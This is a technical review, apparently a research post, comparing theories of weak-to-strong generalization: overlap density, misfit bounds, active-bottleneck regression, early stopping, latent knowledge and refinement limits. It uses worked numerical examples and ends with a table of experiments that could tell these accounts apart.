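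The post more usefully warns that too much overlap is a risk, because a student that only sees hard patterns together with easy ones may fail when they appear separately. The experiments are a weak test of this because each dataset's training and test examples come from the same collection. A better test would train on reviews in which sarcasm always comes with a refund request, then test on a site where customers are sarcastic but never ask for refunds. The gain on hard-only points in the synthetic data shows that a student can cope without the easy pattern in a simple case, but it doesn't show that a large model would.

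In all 28 datasets, the model chooses between fixed labels. Shin and colleagues suggest extending the work to generative tasks such as reasoning, which would require changes to both halves of their detector. A worked solution to a maths problem has no top class whose probability could measure the weak model's confidence, and the probability of its exact wording depends on style as well as correctness. The pseudolabel could also be partly right, with three good steps and then a bad one, and the hard pattern might matter only for the last step. A detector might have to score individual steps instead of whole examples.

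It would also need a measure of confidence that works on such problems, and the results of Lang and colleagues suggest that this will be difficult. Even when they trained their classifier on GSM8K itself, it predicted the strong model's success there less well than on any of the other four tasks.

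## Gains that do not depend on overlap points

In several mathematical models, a student can beat its weak supervisor without learning any hard pattern, because it fails to copy some of the supervisor's errors. So the claim by Shin and colleagues that weak-to-strong generalization tracks the number of overlap points can't hold in general. The theories differ on what stops the student from copying those errors.

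### Errors the student cannot represent

Suppose a weak model predicts star ratings for two equally common reviews, "I want a refund" and "Please give me my money back". Both deserve 2 stars, but the weak model predicts 5 for the refund review and 1 for the other. The strong model represents the two reviews identically, so it has to give them the same rating. The rating that best fits the weak labels is their average, 3. The average squared differences are:

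- weak model and truth: (3² + 1²)/2 = 5
- student and weak labels: (2² + 2²)/2 = 4
- student and truth: (1² + 1²)/2 = 1

The student's error of 1 equals the weak model's error of 5 minus their disagreement of 4. The student reproduces only the part of the weak model's error that it can represent, which is one star too many on both reviews.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this for numerical predictions. They call the student's disagreement with the weak labels the misfit, and show that

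student's error ≤ weak model's error − misfit

The proof is geometric. The student picks the function closest to the weak labels from the set it can represent, and the true function is also in that set. If the set is convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members, Pythagoras' theorem gives the inequality. The set is convex when only a linear last layer is trained. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, but a second version adds error terms for a finite sample and for a true function slightly outside the set.

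Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on properties of molecules, such as solubility, and found that the gain rose with the misfit. They suggest choosing among several weakly trained students by subtracting each student's misfit from its weak model's error and taking the student with the smallest result. On one dataset, this rule picked the best of eight students. But that student's error was 1.07, above the limit of 0.90 given by the simple inequality, and the other seven also exceeded their limits. The chosen student had learned from the largest weak model, so it may have been the obvious choice anyway. The rule also requires true labels to measure the weak model's error.

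A student's disagreement with its teacher helps only if the student can represent the true function. When Charikar and colleagues pretrained both networks on very little data, the larger one learned worse features than the smaller one. Its disagreement with the smaller network's labels then measured how much accuracy it had lost.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification for a student that averages the outputs of many linear classifiers and is trained with a loss that swaps the usual roles of label and prediction. They used GPT-2 to supervise larger GPT-2 models on four language datasets, including SciQ and Amazon Polarity. Larger students disagreed more with the weak labels and had lower test loss. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju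 think this is largely because even the strong models couldn't represent the true labels exactly. Their theorem also concerns loss, so it doesn't guarantee better accuracy.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes the requirements that the set be convex and contain the truth, but it requires the student to approach an average over possible weak models rather than match the one that labelled its data. A large enough student does this in a worked regression example.

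Misfit theory favours collecting examples on which the weak model's errors are inconsistent in the strong model's representation, such as many wordings of the same complaint. These examples need not contain a hard pattern. The theory also implies that a high overlap density may not be enough. In Shin and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the student can copy the weak model exactly by setting its weights on the hard half of the input to zero. With unlimited data and the weak model's probabilities as labels, copying would minimise the training loss, so the misfit and the gain would be zero even if every example were an overlap point. The gains in those experiments must therefore depend on the limited amount of data or training.

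### A student no stronger than its teacher

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) analyse a case with no hard pattern. The teacher and student are linear models with the same p features. Each model chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit its training data exactly. The teacher trains on n examples with noisy labels, where n is less than p. The student trains on m new examples labelled by the teacher.

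Suppose a task has two features with true weights (2, 1), but noise has led the teacher to learn (2, 4). Feature 2 varies little and is usually close to zero. The student trains on one example, (2, 0), which the teacher labels 2 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 4. The student learns the smallest weights that fit this label, which are (2, 0). It keeps the teacher's correct weight on feature 1, and its weight on feature 2 is off by 1, whereas the teacher's is off by 3.

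Suppose we add a second example, (1, 0.1), which the teacher labels 2.4. Only the weights (2, 4) fit both labels, so the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. In general, the gain is zero once m reaches p.

Having too few examples to copy the teacher can also harm the student. If the teacher's weights had been (2, 1.5), resetting the weight on feature 2 to zero would have doubled its error. The average effect depends on how much each feature varies. If all features vary equally, the student keeps the same fraction of the teacher's signal as of its error, so it can't gain on average. If some vary much more than others, the student keeps more of what the teacher learned about those features, which can preserve a larger fraction of the signal than of the error.

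Zeinalpour and Najafi let the variance of the i-th feature fall as 1/i^a. They ran simulations with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 examples.

| Exponent a | Variance of label noise | Pseudolabels with which the student beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 18 or more |
| 1.8 | 2 | Any number |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 39 or more |
| 2.2 | 2 | 1 or 2, and 30 or more |

In every row, the gain shrinks to zero as the number of pseudolabels approaches 400. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe the favourable range as intermediate, but here it covers most values below 400. For exponents above 1 and up to 2, they show that setting the number of pseudolabels to any fixed fraction of p, with the fraction below 1, falls in the favourable range once p is large enough.

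A student can therefore beat its supervisor without overlap points, at least when the measure is squared error. This weakens the overlap account less than it seems to, because the teacher could have made the same gain without a student. In this model, the best linear method for learning from the teacher's noisy labels is ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with a penalty equal to the noise variance. No student trained on the teacher's predictions can beat a teacher trained that way. By contrast, better regularisation won't fix a weak model's inability to recognise sarcasm. Lower squared error also need not change any classification. If the true score is 1 and the prediction falls from 5 to 3, the error shrinks but the prediction is still positive.

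Zeinalpour and Najafi also study a student that is stronger than its teacher. Each model receives the input as random combinations of its coordinates, and the student has more of these combinations. The teacher learns from unlimited, noise-free data, so all of its error comes from having too few combinations. One of their simulations has 400 coordinates, of which 20 carry the signal, and gives the teacher 16 combinations. If the student has 320 combinations, their formulas predict a gain with about 45 to 143 pseudolabels, no gain between about 143 and 649, and a gain again above that. With fewer than 320 pseudolabels, the shortage of examples limits what the student can copy, and with more than 320, the limit is its number of combinations.

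Every example here could be counted as an overlap point, since each contains signal that the teacher's features capture and signal that they miss. The overlap density would then be 100% throughout, so it couldn't explain why the student gains with 100 pseudolabels but not with 400.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

Medvedev et al. showed that early stopping can produce the gain in networks whose first layer stays random. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, calculated how large it can be. Their teacher has a limited number of neurons and fits the true function as well as its width allows, while the student is infinitely wide and has unlimited pseudolabelled data.

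The teacher's predictions split into components that the student learns at different speeds. After training for time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. Suppose the true signal has speed 1 and a component made up of the teacher's errors has speed 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the signal and 5% of the errors. At t = 500, it has learned 99% of the errors too.

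For example, suppose the target is a single component of size 1 and the teacher's squared error is 0.1. Because the teacher is the best fit for its width, its predictions contain 0.9 of the target. The missing 0.1 contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and spurious components contribute the other 0.09. A student that stops training at the right time can remove nearly all of the spurious part but can't restore the missing signal, so its error is about 0.01, the square of the teacher's.

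Oliveira and Paquette prove that no stopping time can do better than the square, and that a suitable one comes within a constant factor of it for targets of this simple kind. Their proofs concern formulas that approximate the networks' errors, and they support this approximation with simulations and an explicit assumption. If the target has several components with different speeds, no single stopping time may suit them all, and the gain can be smaller.

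This theory can't help decide which examples to collect, because the student trains on the entire population. It supports using a wider student and choosing a good stopping time. Early stopping also helps in the model of Oh and colleagues, where the student learns a hard pattern from overlap points, so evidence that early stopping helps doesn't count against overlap.

### Knowledge the student already has

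Burns and colleagues expected weak labels to bring out abilities the strong model had already acquired. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) turns this idea into a model of reward learning. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, each of which depends on one direction in a d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search for each direction to a subspace of s dimensions but hasn't found the direction itself. The weak model has learned one task, and its estimate of that task's direction is almost exact.

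The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them within the relevant subspace, and the weak model scores them. The student needs roughly s^1.5 examples to find the direction. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For one type of task, the corresponding estimate for training the weak model is 10 billion.

The guarantee doesn't show that the student outperforms the weak model on the weak model's own task, because it allows the student's error in the direction to be as large as the weak model's. The student's advantage is that it keeps its other abilities. Awano and Suzuki also prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the correct reward for the same task can make the model forget similar tasks. But they use general inputs for ordinary fine-tuning and inputs from the student for the weak labels, so the choice of inputs may matter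 as much as the source of the labels.

On this account, a researcher should collect inputs that the strong model already associates with the task. For s = 100, the share of inputs from outside the task has to be well below 10%. This account could be compatible with overlap density. Pretraining would determine which hard patterns the student can recognise, and overlap points would connect one of those patterns to the label. Awano and Suzuki's model doesn't test that combination, because the weak model in it already knows the relevant feature.

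### Biases that more data will not remove

Some errors remain no matter how much data the student receives. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that a strong model's answers come from a mixture of hidden concepts, and that alignment means changing the proportions. The weak labels favour the right concepts but carry the weak model's bias.

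Suppose a strong model can answer formally or casually, and the task calls for formal answers only. If it trains directly on the weak model's formal answers, it also learns the mistakes in them. Somerstep and colleagues prove that such training doesn't converge to the target, even with unlimited data and even when data from the original strong model is added. In their test on GSM8K's maths problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo failed to learn any mathematical reasoning from weaker models.

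In label refinement, the strong model sees a few weak answers in its prompt, infers what kind of answer is wanted, and writes new labels that replace the weak answers in training. If it infers the wrong concept 10% of the time, then 10% of the new labels follow that concept, for example by being casual, no matter how many questions it answers. Somerstep and colleagues show that an idealised procedure can correct for these errors, but they describe it as impractical.

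These results limit how close the student can get to the truth, but they don't rule out a biased student that is still better than its supervisor. They also suggest that selecting overlap points would fail if the weak model makes the same mistake on most of them, because a dataset with more of these points would teach that mistake more reliably.

### Changing the supervisor

If the student filters out some errors and inherits others, changing the supervisor may be more effective than changing the data. *Accuracy Is Not Value* makes this precise for students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear layer trained with squared error on a frozen model.

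The two refund reviews show that a more accurate supervisor can produce a less accurate student. The original weak model predicted 5 and 1 stars, with an error of 5, and its student had an error of 1. Suppose another supervisor predicts 3.5 for both reviews. Its error is 1.5² = 2.25, less than half that of the original weak model. But the student can represent this mistake and copies it exactly, so its error is also 2.25, more than twice that of the original student.

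In the simplest case, the gain from any supervisor is the part of its error that the student filters out, minus the error the student would have if trained on true labels. No method can reliably determine this gain without true labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows this by constructing two situations in which the inputs and all the supervisors' and students' predictions are identical, but the true values differ, so the same supervisor makes its student worse in one situation and better in the other.

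A modest number of true labels can be enough to choose among four supervisors, because the choice requires estimating at most three unknown quantities, however large the student's representation is. This holds only for linear students, so it doesn't cover full fine-tuning.

Shin and colleagues' detector doesn't check whether the pseudolabels are right. This limitation is similar to the one in the impossibility result, although that result doesn't concern selecting examples. True labels for a few dozen of the selected points would show whether many of the pseudolabels are wrong.

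### Experiments that could separate the accounts

The theories make different predictions about what would change the student's gain:

| Change to the experiment | Overlap points | Misfit | Too few pseudolabels to copy the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| More overlap points in a training set of fixed size | The gain rises | The gain rises only if the student can represent less of the weak model's error | No change, unless the selected points alter how the features vary |
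| Unlimited pseudolabels | The gain persists | The gain persists if the student can't represent all the errors | The gain disappears if both models have the same features |
| Ideal regularisation of the weak model | The gain persists, because the weak model still can't use the hard pattern | Depends on the errors that remain | The gain disappears if both models have the same features |

In the experiments on real data, Shin and colleagues varied the overlap density while keeping the size of the training set fixed. This supports overlap density as the reason accuracy rose, because the number of pseudolabels didn't change. However, cleaner labels could also explain the rise.

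The reply doesn't extend to the slight improvement on Amazon Polarity from keeping only the detected overlap points, because this also made the training set smaller. The full set had about 1,825 examples, fewer than the student's roughly 4,000 weights, and in this range a smaller set can produce a better student under Zeinalpour and Najafi's theory. Training another student on an equally small random sample would show whether size alone explains the improvement.

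Misfit and overlap are harder to separate, because overlap points may be one reason why a student disagrees with its supervisor. The two accounts predict useful disagreements on different examples. A student that is only averaging out inconsistent errors should correct many mistakes on examples with an easy pattern, not mainly those on hard-only examples. Reporting the students' test accuracy separately for each kind of point would therefore help distinguish misfit from overlap, as well as help with the question of cleaner labels.
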